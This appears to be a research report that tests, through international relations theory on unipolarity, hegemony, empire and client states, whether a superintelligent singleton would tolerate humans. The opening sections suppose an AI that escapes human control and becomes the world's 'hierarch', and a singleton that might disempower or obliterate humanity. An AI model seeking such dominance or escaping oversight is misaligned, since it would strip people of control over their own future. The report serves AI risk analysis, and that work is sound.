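# Do dominant powers tolerate weaker ones? Unipolarity, hegemony and client states as evidence about a superintelligent singleton

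## What dominance means, and what counts as being tolerated

One of the oldest subjects in international relations, the study of how states deal with one another, is what happens when one state is far stronger than those around it. Strong states have protected weak neighbours, governed them through their own kings, absorbed them, driven out their people and sometimes killed nearly everyone. Scholars explain the differences by the losses conquest would bring, how useful the weak are to the strong, what the strong fear, and who else is watching.

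A few writers now apply this material to superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a state with a decisive lead in such AI could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", and that an AI which escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch". They think human survival would then be in danger. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumes an equally large imbalance of power but is more hopeful. Economists and political scientists have long studied how to restrain rulers who are much stronger than their subjects, and Thompson argues that the incentives they identified would also restrain a superintelligence. Testing that claim against history requires knowing which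 kind of dominance the history involves.

### Unipolarity, hegemony and empire

Writers on American power after the Cold War have called it an empire, a hegemony and an imperium, among other terms. In *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*, Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2011) complain that this variety "obscures more than it reveals", and they separate what a state has from what it can get others to do. Unipolarity concerns what states have. It describes how material capabilities are distributed among them, including population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed force and competent institutions. A "pole" is a state that holds an especially large share of these capabilities and excels in all of them at once. By their account, scholars largely agree that the world had four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950 and one by the 1990s. In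 2009 the United States accounted for 43 percent of the world's military spending and roughly a fifth of its economic output. Hegemony and empire are political relationships, which a state may lack even if it has the capabilities of a pole.

Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) gives a stricter, three-part definition of a unipolar system. First, the system consists of formally independent states. Monteiro quotes Robert Jervis's statement in *Unipolarity* (2009) that unipolarity implies "many juridically equal nation-states, something an empire denies". Second, the system is anarchic, meaning that no authority stands above the states. The strongest state's advantage is incomplete, so the others keep a good deal of freedom and can go their own way on matters they care about more than it does. Third, the system contains only one great power, the unipole, and stops being unipolar as soon as a competitor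 appears.

How incomplete the advantage is becomes plain from the way Monteiro sorts everyone else. A "major power" needs only a plausible chance of avoiding defeat if a stronger state launches an all-out war against it. In 2011 that meant the eight nuclear-armed countries other than the United States, North Korea among them. Every other state is a "minor power", unable to deter the unipole. Rich Japan sits in this group alongside Niue, a Pacific island whose economy is about a million times smaller. (His theory that a unipole tends to end up at war with weak states that resist it is mostly about this second group.)

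"Hegemon" has two meanings. In the looser sense, a hegemon is a state strong enough to set the rules for others, and many authors call the United States a hegemon on that ground. Monteiro uses the word only for a state that can control the external behaviour of all other states. If a unipole grew that powerful, it would become a hegemon and the system would change from an anarchy into a hierarchy. The United States has never been a hegemon in this strict sense.

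In an empire, one polity (a politically organised community, such as a state, kingdom, city or tribe) rules others that have lost their formal independence. Michael Doyle, in a passage of his book *Empires* reprinted by Postcolonial Brittany, defines the relationship as control over both "the internal and external policy" of the weaker side. A strict hegemon decides whom a weaker state may fight or ally with, while an imperial ruler also has a say in its taxes and succession. Doyle's test is effective control, as Columbia Law School's (2025) summary of his work shows, so he would count as imperial some relationships in which the weaker state is still independent on paper. In this report, those states count as clients.

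Empires also work differently from systems of independent states. Nexon and Wright (2007), in *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*, describe them as rule through local intermediaries, with a distinctive contract between the core and its peripheries. Weak independent states can join forces against a strong one, a mechanism theorists call the balance of power, but in an empire divide and rule replaces it. Monteiro leaves empires out of his theory for this reason.

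All this limits what the historical record can show. There have been many empires, and Monteiro lists Egypt, Persia, China and Rome, but he finds only one unipolar system, the world since the end of the Cold War. Napoleon's France doesn't qualify because it could not match the British navy, and the United States of the late 1940s doesn't because Soviet land forces offset its power. Jervis, in the 2011 book version of *Unipolarity*, admits that scholars have "neither a powerful theory nor much evidence" about how such systems work. He asks how this one would have worked had the unipole been Nazi Germany or Stalin's Soviet Union, which a single case cannot show. Because the only unipole has been a liberal democracy, it is hard to tell how much of its conduct comes from unmatched power and how much from the kind of country it is. Unipolarity may also be over; a reply to two leading defenders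 of the unipolar view, published by the Cato Institute, calls it "an artifact of the past". Most of what historians know about how the strong treat the weak therefore comes from powers that had a serious rival somewhere.

### The singleton

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

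No state in history has come close to being a singleton. A unipole has to live with states that can deter it. A strict hegemon controls what other states do abroad but may leave their domestic affairs alone. Even the largest empires bordered other powers, as Rome bordered Persia, and had provinces that might revolt with some hope of success. A singleton has no such neighbours or provinces. Bostrom's definition excludes even a government of the whole Earth if independent space colonies lie within reach.

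The definition leaves open how a singleton treats weaker agents. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine and even a moral code that everyone ends up enforcing on everyone else. He allows that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. It might contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, and a machine singleton might stay so far in the background that the inhabitants would hardly notice it from day to day. The LessWrong wiki entry *Singleton* adds that a singleton might instead obliterate a civilisation on coming to power. Whether a singleton would tolerate weaker agents therefore depends on what it wants and what it would gain or lose by tolerating them.

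A singleton by definition lacks some of the protections that Bostrom says limit the damage when a single state goes bad. Better-run competitors may overtake such a state, other states may invade or intervene, and some of its people may leave. Foreign technology spreads into it, and the example of happier societies may inspire reform or revolution. Bostrom concludes that none of this would work against a bad singleton, which might also be "perpetually stable" if its surveillance and security technology were good enough.

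Several superintelligences might coexist and check one another, and Thompson considers a world in which humans can flee from one to another. Hope for human survival is harder to justify if there is a singleton, meaning a single superintelligence with no rivals, and it then depends most on the historical analogy.

### Six outcomes for the weaker side

"Tolerated" covers a wide range of fates. Ordered roughly from best to worst for the weaker party, they are:

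1. The weaker side keeps full independence. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and lies within easy reach of the United States. In 1987 its president, Óscar Arias, nonetheless brokered a Central American peace plan that the Reagan administration disliked.
2. It becomes a client state, formally separate, with a government that follows the stronger state's wishes in exchange for support. Hungary had its own ministries and its own seat at the United Nations under Soviet domination, but when its government tried to leave the Soviet alliance in 1956, Soviet troops crushed the attempt.
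3. It comes under indirect rule, in which the dominant power governs through the weaker polity's own rulers or an allied local group. The Nizams of Hyderabad, in southern India, kept their throne and their own coinage while the British ran their foreign relations and posted an official at their court.
4. The dominant power annexes it and leaves the people in place. Prussia swallowed the Kingdom of Hanover in 1866 and deposed the king. The Hanoverians stayed in their towns and on their farms as Prussian subjects.
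5. The dominant power expels the people. In 1838 American troops rounded up most of the Cherokee in the south-east of the United States and forced them west to what is now Oklahoma. Thousands died.
6. The dominant power exterminates them. In the 1750s the Qing dynasty's armies conquered the Dzungars, a people of the Central Asian steppe, and massacred them on the Qianlong emperor's orders. Between the killing, smallpox and flight, much of their homeland emptied.

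The order depends first on how much self-government the weaker side keeps, then on how much of its land and how many of its lives it keeps. It does not always match welfare, because life under a mild annexation can easily be better than life under a client dictator.

In the first four outcomes, humans facing a singleton would go on living where they live. Expulsion is harder to apply to a singleton, because it requires somewhere to send people, and by definition there is nowhere within reach outside a singleton's control. The nearest equivalent would be confinement to land it had no use for at the time. The Cherokee case suggests that even this might not last, since by 1907 Congress had broken up their communal lands in the west too.

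Writers on AI also use different standards for what counts as being tolerated. Thompson asks mainly whether humanity avoids catastrophe, and accepts that its welfare worsens in each successive scenario. Other authors would regard some of those futures as catastrophes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Thompson quotes, worries that humans "could end up permanently disempowered", which would be true of a humanity held for ever under indirect rule, even if everyone survived. The argument from history first has to meet the lower standard, which is that people survive.

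### The death of a state and the death of its people

Most of the statistics in this field concern states, but the AI question concerns populations. Scholars define state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Hanover died in this sense in 1866, but its population survived. A polity can also survive when many of its people die. The Cherokee adopted a new constitution in the west in 1839, after an expulsion that killed a large part of the people.

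The way researchers build their lists widens the gap. Monteiro, like many others, takes his wars from the Correlates of War project, whose catalogue starts in 1816, and he uses only its list of wars between states. Before 1920, the project counts a polity as a state only if it has more than half a million people and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. This rule excludes the Cherokee, and the Dzungars are missing because the Qing destroyed them two generations before the catalogue begins.

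Treating survival rates for states as survival rates for peoples therefore introduces two errors. An annexation like Hanover's counts as a death, which makes the strong look more lethal than they were. Some of the worst cases are also left out, because the victims were never listed as states, and this makes the strong look gentler than they were. The second error is probably more serious here, because humans under a singleton would be more like the Dzungars than Hanover in having no foreign embassies and no outside ally to recognise them.

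### The inference under test

The argument from history to a surviving humanity has four steps.

1. Dominant states have often preserved weaker polities.
2. They did so because of certain incentives.
3. A superintelligent singleton would face the same incentives.
4. So it would preserve humans.

Thompson comes close to making this argument in full, but he works from economic models of predatory rulers rather than a count of cases. Few people would deny the first step, because it is qualified by "often". But that step is about polities and the conclusion is about people, so anyone defending the argument has to show that the incentives protected populations as well as governments.

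The dispute is mainly about the second and third steps. The second is a claim about causes. A historian can agree that a strong state spared a weak one, but think it did so because a rival would have objected or because of its leaders' beliefs. Jervis's question about a Nazi unipole is relevant to the latter explanation. The third step assumes that a singleton would be like past powers. A sceptic can accept the history and reply that emperors needed peasants to tax, while a machine that builds its own workers may not need people. The argument also depends on whether any one incentive was enough to restrain the strong, in which case only one has to apply to a singleton, or whether they worked only together, in which case losing one could make the others ineffective.

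Whether a dominant power tolerates a weaker one depends on four things: whether ruling through the weaker power takes fewer resources than replacing it, whether the dominant power needs what the weaker one produces, whether it fears what the weaker one may become, and whether its restraint comes from rivals and norms outside the relationship.

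## The view that a dominant state gains by sustaining others: hegemonic stability theory

In the 1970s three American scholars, Charles Kindleberger, Stephen Krasner and Robert Gilpin, argued that the world economy is most open and stable when a single state dominates it. They thought the dominant state gains so much from this system that it will maintain it, and that weaker states usually benefit too. "Hegemon" here has its looser meaning of a state that sets the rules. The two standard cases are Britain in the late nineteenth century and the United States after 1945. If the theory is right, some dominant powers have supported weaker states because they gained from it, without needing any particular goodwill.

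The theory appeared when American dominance seemed to be ending. Robert Keohane had compared the postwar United States to "Gulliver among the Lilliputians", but by the 1970s, as Cohen (2008) puts it in *International Political Economy*, "Gulliver was shrinking". The theorists asked what would happen to trade and currencies without a leader, and said much less about conquest.

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep because no country led the world economy. Britain, which had led it before 1914, was no longer able to, and the United States was able but unwilling. A leader in his sense keeps its market open to foreign goods during a recession and lends when credit dries up. Small and medium-sized countries will not do this, since each knows that its own contribution hardly matters and hopes that others will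 contribute. He concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

Krasner's *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976) relies less on the common good than Kindleberger's version of the theory does. *Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner 1989), which also tests the theory against data, explains the difference. Kindleberger assumed that all states want the same thing but cannot organise it, whereas Krasner allowed their interests to differ. In Krasner's version, an open trading system raises the hegemon's income, growth and political power without much disturbing its society, so the hegemon wants openness and has the means to "entice or compel" others to accept it. Other states may have good reason to hold back, because a state that grows richer through trade can still lose ground to a rival that grows faster.

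Gilpin came closest to treating the hegemon as a ruler. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) he described a dominant state that supplies order and rules much as a government does, and that can tax weaker states to help pay for them. The hegemon gets a larger share of the benefits. He also thought that supplying order and rules makes its power more acceptable to other states.

### Why one large state may pay for everyone

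Kindleberger took his mechanism from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which concerns public goods. These are benefits, such as clean air, that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Most groups supply too little of them because each member would rather leave it to the others to provide them. Olson noticed an exception, the "privileged group", in which at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it alone.

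Suppose a public good costs 10 and is worth 15 to one large state and 1 to each of ten small ones. No small state would spend 10 to get 1, but the large state comes out 5 ahead even if it pays the whole cost, so it pays. Each small state gets its 1 without contributing, and at least in that sense the weak exploit the strong.

If the good is worth 9 to the large state instead of 15, the eleven states together would still gain 19 from something that costs 10. But no state has reason to buy it alone, so it does not get made unless they can organise a joint payment. This is a simplified version of Kindleberger's account of the 1930s.

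In the first case, the large state decides only by comparing 15 with 10, so the small states' gains don't affect its decision. The small states benefit because it cannot keep the good from them, and they would benefit equally if it disliked them.

### Making the weak pay

A state strong enough to supply the good alone may also be strong enough to make others pay for it. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, pointed out that writers had been treating two theories as one. The hegemon pays in the "benevolent" strand, but forces the others to contribute in the "coercive" strand, which is closer to Gilpin.

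Using the same numbers, suppose the large state can inflict damage worth 2 on any small state that refuses to pay its levy.

| Who pays the 10 | Large state's net gain | Each small state's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so there is no good | 0 | 0 |
| The large state pays it all | 5 | 1 |
| Each small state pays 0.8, the large state pays the rest | 13 | 0.2 |
| Each small state pays 1.5, the large state keeps the surplus | 20 | −0.5 |

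Coercion with a levy of 0.8 leaves the small states better off than they would be without the good, but a levy of 1.5 leaves them worse off than if the good and the hegemon had never existed. They still pay the higher levy because refusing would leave them at −1 (the good is worth 1 to them, minus damage of 2). The world's total gain is 15 in all three cases where the good exists, and an observer who measured only how much order the hegemon produced could not tell them apart.

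According to Gilpin, a hegemon would keep the levy below 1 because it wants its power to be acceptable. Lanoszka (2011), in *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, infers that a levy bigger than the benefit would defeat its own purpose. This applies only to a hegemon that cares about acceptance, or one that has bound itself to rules to win it, as John Ikenberry thinks the United States did after 1945. The hegemon also has a reason to limit the levy if heavy taxation shrinks what the weak produce, which gives it what economists call an encompassing interest in their prosperity. The example leaves that out by fixing the amounts in advance. Lanoszka adds that consent is hard to identify when one side is so much stronger, since a weak state may agree only because it has no alternative.

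Snidal mainly objected to the claim that a hegemon is necessary. Both strands assume that states cannot act collectively, which he thought would usually be false. Suppose the large state declines and three middle-sized states take its place, each valuing the good at 5. None will pay the full cost of 10 alone, but if they split it, each pays about 3.3 and gains about 1.7. If one dropped out, the other two would only break even, and the arrangement would probably collapse. Each can see this, so each has a reason to stay in. The ten small states still get their benefit of 1 for free, compared with the −0.5 they had under the heavy levy.

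Snidal's own models lead to the same conclusion, that a hegemon's decline can leave states collectively better off, with the gains shared more fairly. This is partly because a hegemon paying alone stops when one more unit of the good would cost more than it is worth to the hegemon, even if the world as a whole would gain from it. States that share the cost can provide more of the good than the hegemon would alone.

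A later model gives some support to this. In *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008), the strongest state chooses a coalition and how much effort to demand from it, round after round. The same effort burdens every member equally, but a larger state's effort produces more. A very strong leader tends to demand a lot from a few partners, while a weaker one accepts smaller contributions from many, so participation generally rises as the hegemon declines. *Choosing How to Cooperate* describes the original theory as "rather thoroughly discredited", though it still takes it as obvious that the distribution of power matters.

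### Would a large trader rather exploit small ones?

Free trade may not be a public good. Joanne Gowa pointed out that countries can be shut out of it, as China was during the fifteen years it spent negotiating to join the world trading system. If so, small states don't benefit automatically, and the hegemon can choose which of them do.

A hegemon may not even want free trade. John Conybeare used the economics of tariffs to argue in 1984 that hegemons may have the greatest incentive of all to exploit weaker countries. A small country that taxes imports mostly hurts itself, because foreign sellers take their goods elsewhere. A very large buyer doesn't face this risk, because sellers have no other market big enough to replace it.

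Suppose a large state grows no grain and imports 100 units at a price of 10 per unit. It imposes a tariff of 2 per unit. Its consumers now pay 11 and buy only 90 units, while foreign farmers receive 9. The treasury collects 180. Consumers lose about 95, counting the higher price and the grain they no longer buy, so the large state gains about 85 overall. The foreign farmers lose about 95, leaving the world poorer by 10.

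Gowa replied in 1989 that a hegemon has to think about its reputation. Stone and colleagues summarise the exchange in a sentence, so the reasoning here is a reconstruction. Other states that remember the tariff may close their own markets or refuse the next agreement, and if the hegemon loses more than 85 a year as a result, the tariff was a mistake. Restraint therefore benefits the hegemon when it expects to need the others' cooperation for a long time and they are able to withhold it. The second condition becomes harder to meet as the hegemon grows, because a country with only one possible customer can't easily punish that customer.

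More recent work suggests that political ambitions do not make a large trader more lenient. *Optimal Tariffs with Geopolitical Alignment* (Becko, Grossman and Helpman, 2025) considers a hegemon that wants small states' allegiance as well as income. Whether it is alone or competing with a second great power, its best tariff is higher than that of a large trader interested only in income, presumably because a high general tariff makes the exemptions it offers friendly states more valuable. Such a hegemon wants small states to exist, but it also wants them to follow its lead.

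### What happened after American power declined

The early theorists believed that the United States had lost its dominance by the mid-1970s, and Krasner dated the start of serious decline as early as 1960. They therefore predicted that trade and finance would become more closed and less stable.

Webb and Krasner checked this in 1989 and found that American power had fallen until about 1970, when the decline mostly stopped. The United States produced 58 percent of the industrial democracies' combined output in 1953 and 40 percent in 1970. Its share of the world's monetary reserves fell from half in 1950 to under a sixth in 1970. In 1986 its share of output was still 40 percent, and its share of world trade was slightly higher than in 1970.

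The world economy kept becoming more open after the war, with trade growing faster than output in every decade. Trade grew about 1.45 times as fast as output in the 1960s and still 1.38 times as fast in the 1980s, although both were growing much more slowly by then. Between 1970 and 1987, trade rose from 11 to 22 percent of output in the United States and from 40 to 58 percent in West Germany. Net international bank lending rose from $12 billion in 1964 to nearly $1.5 trillion in 1985. There is less evidence that the economy became less stable or less open. Exchange rates and oil prices had become less stable, and quotas and similar restrictions covered about 27 percent of industrial countries' imports by 1983, but there were no comparable figures for the 1950s. Webb and Krasner concluded that if the theory means stability is possible only under a hegemon, and the United States had ceased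 to be one, then the world economy had "performed too well, and remained too open".

They offered several possible answers. The United States might still have been a hegemon. Institutions and business interests might outlast the power that created them, but no one had worked out for how long. Kindleberger was mostly concerned with crises, and in the debt crisis of the early 1980s the United States kept its market open and provided emergency loans.

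The explanation they favoured, that liberal trade after 1945 had involved only countries on the American side of the Cold War, matters most for whether the strong sustain the weak. Krasner had already observed in 1976 that Washington tolerated European and Japanese protectionism to keep those regions within its sphere. On this reading, some of the generosity that the theory attributes to dominance came from having a rival. Nineteenth-century Britain is the better case of a hegemon without a rival, but it was a much smaller part of the world economy than the United States was in the twentieth century.

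### Two centuries of treaties

*Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025) is an ambitious recent test of the theory. It assumes that countries prefer different policies, from industrial standards to forms of government, and that they trade more when their policies are similar. A hegemon in this model is a very large economy. Every other country wants access to its market and so has a reason to adopt its policies. That reason gets stronger as more countries adopt them, because doing so also improves trade with all the other adopters.

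In the model, small countries are placed around a circle according to the policies they prefer. Let η be the hegemon's size relative to all the small countries together, α the loss to a country from departing from its preferred policy, β the damage that policy differences do to trade, and T the gain from trade. Every country can end up aligned with the hegemon if η is at least α/(βT) − 1. Every country can end up keeping its own policy if η is at most α/(βT). Either outcome is possible when η is between these two values.

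When α/(βT) is 1.5, η is 0.6 and welfare is measured in units of βT, alignment by the whole world gives the country closest to the hegemon's preferences a gain of 0.25 and the country furthest away a loss of 0.2. The furthest country aligns anyway, because it would lose 0.25 if it held out alone. Nobody has threatened it, but the other countries' alignment has made keeping its own policies worse than conforming. Total welfare still rises in the model, since most countries are closer to the hegemon than this one.

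Broner and colleagues then let the hegemon threaten to refuse trade with any country that does not adopt its policies, or that trades with countries that don't. Only medium-sized hegemons make this threat. Very small ones don't because too few countries would join them, and very large ones don't because every country conforms anyway. The threats can push the world into an alignment that harms the distant countries more than it benefits the near ones. This makes it harder to infer a dominant power's character from its behaviour, because a hegemon that makes no threats may be benign or may be so large that it doesn't need them.

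The economists assembled 76,849 international treaties signed between 1800 and 2020, about 71,000 of them between two parties. They measured how closely two countries' policies match by the number of treaties the two have signed. They counted as a hegemon any state with more than a tenth of the world's total on an index that combines military, economic, technological and diplomatic strength, so there can be several hegemons at once.

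Hegemonic status is associated with signing an extra 5 to 8 percentage points of all the treaties signed in a decade, after accounting for a country's economic weight, its population and its lasting characteristics. That is a big difference, since even the largest powers account for only 10 to 25 percent. Countries that sign more treaties with each other also tend to trade more with each other. A country that moved from 26 to 47 treaties with the United States over twenty years, roughly the difference between Ethiopia and Belgium, would trade an estimated 21 percent more with it. Comparing each pair of countries only with itself over time lowers the estimate to about 8 percent. Two countries that both sign an unusually large share of their treaties with the United States also trade around 5 percent more with each other.

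The paper warns that these are correlations, and countries might sign treaties because they already trade. But treaties signed ten to twenty years earlier help predict today's trade, while treaties signed in the following ten years do not. After 1990, treaties between eastern Europe and the West also multiplied before trade did.

Their index also helps with the puzzle that Webb and Krasner left. It puts the United States at two to three times the Soviet Union's strength for much of the Cold War and at about five times its nearest competitor in the 1990s. The decline that worried scholars in the 1970s was therefore real but modest, which supports the argument that the United States had remained a hegemon. The index shows a much steeper decline more recently, as China has risen, and the number of new treaties has dropped since 2001 about as sharply as it did in the two world wars. This is what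 the theory predicts, though one episode doesn't establish a cause.

A treaty count doesn't distinguish treaties that a weak state wanted from those it could not refuse, which matters more here than it does for economists studying trade. Like the standard lists of wars, the database also omits the weakest parties, leaving out about 3,000 treaties signed by "tribes or villages" and 821 signed by colonies. The first group presumably includes many of the United States' treaties with Native American nations, such as the 1835 treaty it used to justify expelling the Cherokee.

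### Where the weaker states come from

These theorists all assumed that weaker states would exist, without trying to explain why, and asked how the hegemon would deal with them. In an earlier draft of the treaty study, also called *Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2024), the model "takes the number of countries as given". The hegemon in the model can choose policies and cut off trade, but it cannot annex a country or remove its people. Each region also makes a product that no other region makes, so by assumption the hegemon would lose something if any country disappeared.

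In the model, a hegemon does have one reason to leave a willing partner alone. A fully aligned country trades with it as freely as one of its own regions does, so annexation would bring no further gain from trade. This reason doesn't apply to a country that refuses to align, and a hegemon able to annex such a country and impose its own policies might well profit.

Olson's example has a similar gap. Without the ten small states, the large one would still pay 10 to get 15. If a single state could enjoy the good alone, as with a sea cleared of pirates, supplying it is not evidence of whether the supplier wants neighbours. Only goods that require other participants, such as an open market or a widely used currency, give the hegemon a reason to care whether the weak survive. Even then, it needs participants more than it needs independent states. Britain, for example, repealed its tariffs on imported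 grain in 1846, the classic act of a liberal hegemon, but it annexed the Punjab in 1849 and later imported wheat from there.

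## The view that an unmatched power fights the weak states that resist it

Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that American dominance would last for decades and that it made the world more peaceful. When the Soviet Union collapsed, most scholars had expected that dominance to be brief. No other state could expect to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States, so none would adopt a policy that depended on winning one. This removed the contest for leadership that had divided earlier great powers. Nearly every other state was also better off siding with the United States, because it would lose too much by resisting.

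The leader also helps keep the peace. In Wohlforth's account, the United States has the means and the motive to maintain alliances that calm local quarrels, so second-rank powers don't have to arm against each other. Once it takes a side in a dispute, the winner is in little doubt and the parties have less reason to fight. Wohlforth thought this applied less to small states with which the leader had no close ties. He saw the main danger as the United States losing interest in the rest of the world.

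If Wohlforth was right, weak states can gain from a very large imbalance of power, because states don't fight hopeless wars. Monteiro agrees that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one. But he argues that the same imbalance leads the unipole into war with small states, and that Wohlforth overlooked this because he was mainly interested in large ones.

### How a weak state ends up at war with the strongest one

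Monteiro's argument depends on his distinction between major powers, which have nuclear weapons, and minor powers, which cannot deter the unipole. A major power can safely go along with the unipole because it could still defend itself if the unipole turned on it. A minor power that goes along gives up some control over its foreign policy and would have no such defense.

Most minor powers accommodate the unipole. Those most likely to resist are the ones whose local enemy is allied with the unipole, since the unipole's protection of that enemy preserves a situation they already find hard to bear. Monteiro compares them to Japan in 1941 and to Egypt and Syria in 1973, which attacked opponents they knew to be stronger because they found the status quo unacceptable.

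When the world has two or more great powers, a weak state that resists one can look to another for protection. Under unipolarity there is no other great power. The major powers can defend themselves but can't send much force abroad, and they have little reason to risk a quarrel with the unipole. Monteiro calls the weak state's position "extreme self-help". Weak states have always lived without a world government, been unsure of others' intentions and faced great powers they could not deter, but before unipolarity they could usually hope for a sponsor. After American-led forces drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." He thought the war would never have happened if the Soviet Union had still been Iraq's patron.

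Monteiro describes two routes to war. In the first, the isolated state arms itself, if possible with nuclear weapons, which would make it a major power. The unipole wants to prevent this because it could hardly coerce or overthrow the state once it was armed, and because neighbours might follow. It demands that the state stop, but the state refuses because giving in would certainly leave it exposed, while fighting would only probably end in defeat. The unipole then attacks before the weapons are ready.

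On the other route, the weak state tests how much it can get away with. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in August 1990 convinced that the United States would not object. His mistake was understandable, since American leaders were themselves unsure at first whether to intervene, and Margaret Thatcher reportedly had to persuade President Bush. In 1999, Serbia similarly misjudged how much violence in Kosovo the United States would accept. When NATO began bombing, Serbian leaders stalled, hoping that Russia, an old ally and a major power, would get NATO to stop. Russia instead agreed on a settlement plan with the leading Western powers and pressed Serbia to accept NATO's terms.

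Such a war also gives other resisting states a reason to arm faster. Two weeks after Baghdad fell in 2003, North Korea told American officials that it had nuclear weapons.

### The unipole's three strategies

How often a unipole fights weak states depends on what it is trying to do. Monteiro defines the status quo by who holds which territory, who is aligned with whom, and how power is distributed. A unipole that follows "defensive dominance" tries to keep all three as they are. It still fights minor powers that arm or test its limits, as the United States did in Kuwait and Kosovo. Weak states cannot be sure that its moderation will last, so some of them still arm out of fear.

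Under "offensive dominance" the unipole tries to change at least one of the three in its own favour. It makes demands that some weak states can't accept without endangering their survival, which is a further cause of war. Monteiro's example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which aimed to install a friendlier government and end a suspected weapons programme. The programme turned out not to exist.

"Disengagement" means leaving every region except its own to itself. The unipole then fights fewer wars, but states in the regions it leaves, including nuclear-armed ones, may fight each other. It also has to end its alliances and bring its troops home, because after a partial withdrawal resisters would still fear its return. The United States has never tried this. Monteiro's closest evidence is the Kargil War of 1999, when India detected Pakistani troops in Indian-held Kashmir while the United States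 was busy in Kosovo. But Pakistan had begun planning that operation years earlier.

None of these strategies brings general peace. *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (Monteiro 2013) recommends that the United States defend the military status quo and let other economies grow, even though this means fighting minor powers fairly often. Rising states such as China would then have less reason to challenge it militarily.

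The theory covers the causes of war in much more detail than what happens to the losers. Saddam Hussein stayed in power after 1991, and Serbia kept its government in 1999. In 2003 Iraq lost its government but remained a state. The United States did not annex either country or drive out its people. Monteiro expects a unipole to attempt conquest rarely, because nationalism makes conquered territory hard to hold. Wars of the kind he describes have therefore pushed weak states from independence towards clienthood rather than towards the worst outcomes in the historical record.

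### Counting the wars

Monteiro counts the United States as at war in thirteen of the twenty-two years between the end of the Cold War and 2011. That period makes up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's war years. By the same figures, the United States was at war about 15 percent of the time in the rest of its history.

He also compares the period with earlier ones, using "great-power years". The year 1900 counts as eight of these because there were eight great powers, while every year since 1990 counts as one. The last row of the table uses his totals but divides the number of wars by the number of calendar years.

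| | 1816–1945, several great powers | 1946–1989, two | 1990–2011, one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Share of them spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Such wars per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |
| Such wars per 100 ordinary years | 25 | 7 | 18 |

Per great-power year, unipolarity looks more than four times as warlike as either the earlier era of several great powers or the Cold War. Per calendar year, it looks somewhat less warlike than that earlier era but more warlike than the Cold War. The first measure suits a government deciding whether it wants to be a unipole. The second is better for a weak state worried about how often some great power goes to war, although it also counts wars between great powers.

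Both measures leave out colonial wars, because Monteiro counts only wars between recognised states. The first column therefore omits most of the European conquest of Africa, and including it would make the age of several great powers look much worse for weak states. Eleven of the thirteen American war years form one unbroken stretch, from 2001 to 2011, when the United States was fighting in Afghanistan and, for most of that time, also in Iraq.

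Monteiro uses the figures only to argue that the record does not support Wohlforth. He does not offer his cases as a systematic test of the theory, because twenty-two years is too short to show the effects of a structure. The United States also pursued some form of dominance throughout, so there is no period of disengagement to compare.

### Wohlforth's reply and the 2015 exchange

Wohlforth (2012) reviewed the article and conceded that unipolarity alone does not explain why the major powers have been at peace, since that also depends on the unipole's decision to stay involved. He also conceded that his own theory made no definite predictions about wars between strong and weak states. But he rejected the article's main claim, writing, "Unipolarity is peaceful," and called Monteiro's statistics "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He argued that the years since 1990 have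 been the most peaceful since the modern state system emerged in the seventeenth century, whether measured by the number of people killed, the chance that a given state is at war or the chance that a given person dies in organised violence.

Both of those wars soon became campaigns against insurgents, fought alongside new Iraqi and Afghan governments that other states recognised. Wohlforth attributes well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990 to these campaigns, and a theory about states without sponsors does little to explain them. He also doubts that sponsors were ever so valuable, because reliable guarantees are rare in any system and alliances can spread wars as well as deter them. In his view, unipolarity allowed the American interventions but did not require them, so the United States could learn to avoid such wars, as it had after Korea and Vietnam.

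Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. It is quite possible that under unipolarity fewer people die in war and the strongest state attacks small ones more often. But Wohlforth is right that Monteiro is inconsistent. Monteiro promises in his article not to compare unipolarity with other systems, then a few pages later calls it the most conflict-prone system.

Monteiro gave up that comparison in a roundtable on his book (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues 2015). He wrote that wars are so rare that comparing systems is "futile", and that settling the matter would take decades or even centuries more of data. By then he was defending the weaker claim that a preponderance of power is not clearly a force for peace.

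Michael Beckley, one of the reviewers, disputed the mechanism. During the Cold War, a small state's defiance mattered to one superpower because the other might gain from it. A unipole has no such rival, so it has less reason to care what small states do and can more credibly promise to leave them alone. He added that no country had started a new nuclear weapons programme since 1991, which is odd if unipolarity drives weak states to seek the bomb. Monteiro answered that the states most likely to resist, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, already had programmes by then. The loss of a possible sponsor made the bomb more valuable to them. It also made attacking them less risky for the United States, because no other great power would join the war.

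By Monteiro's own count, the nuclear route explained only one major war in 25 years, the invasion of Iraq. Iran has since become a second case. Monteiro wrote in 2011 that the United States would probably oppose an Iranian bomb, by force if necessary, and in June 2025 it attacked three Iranian nuclear sites.

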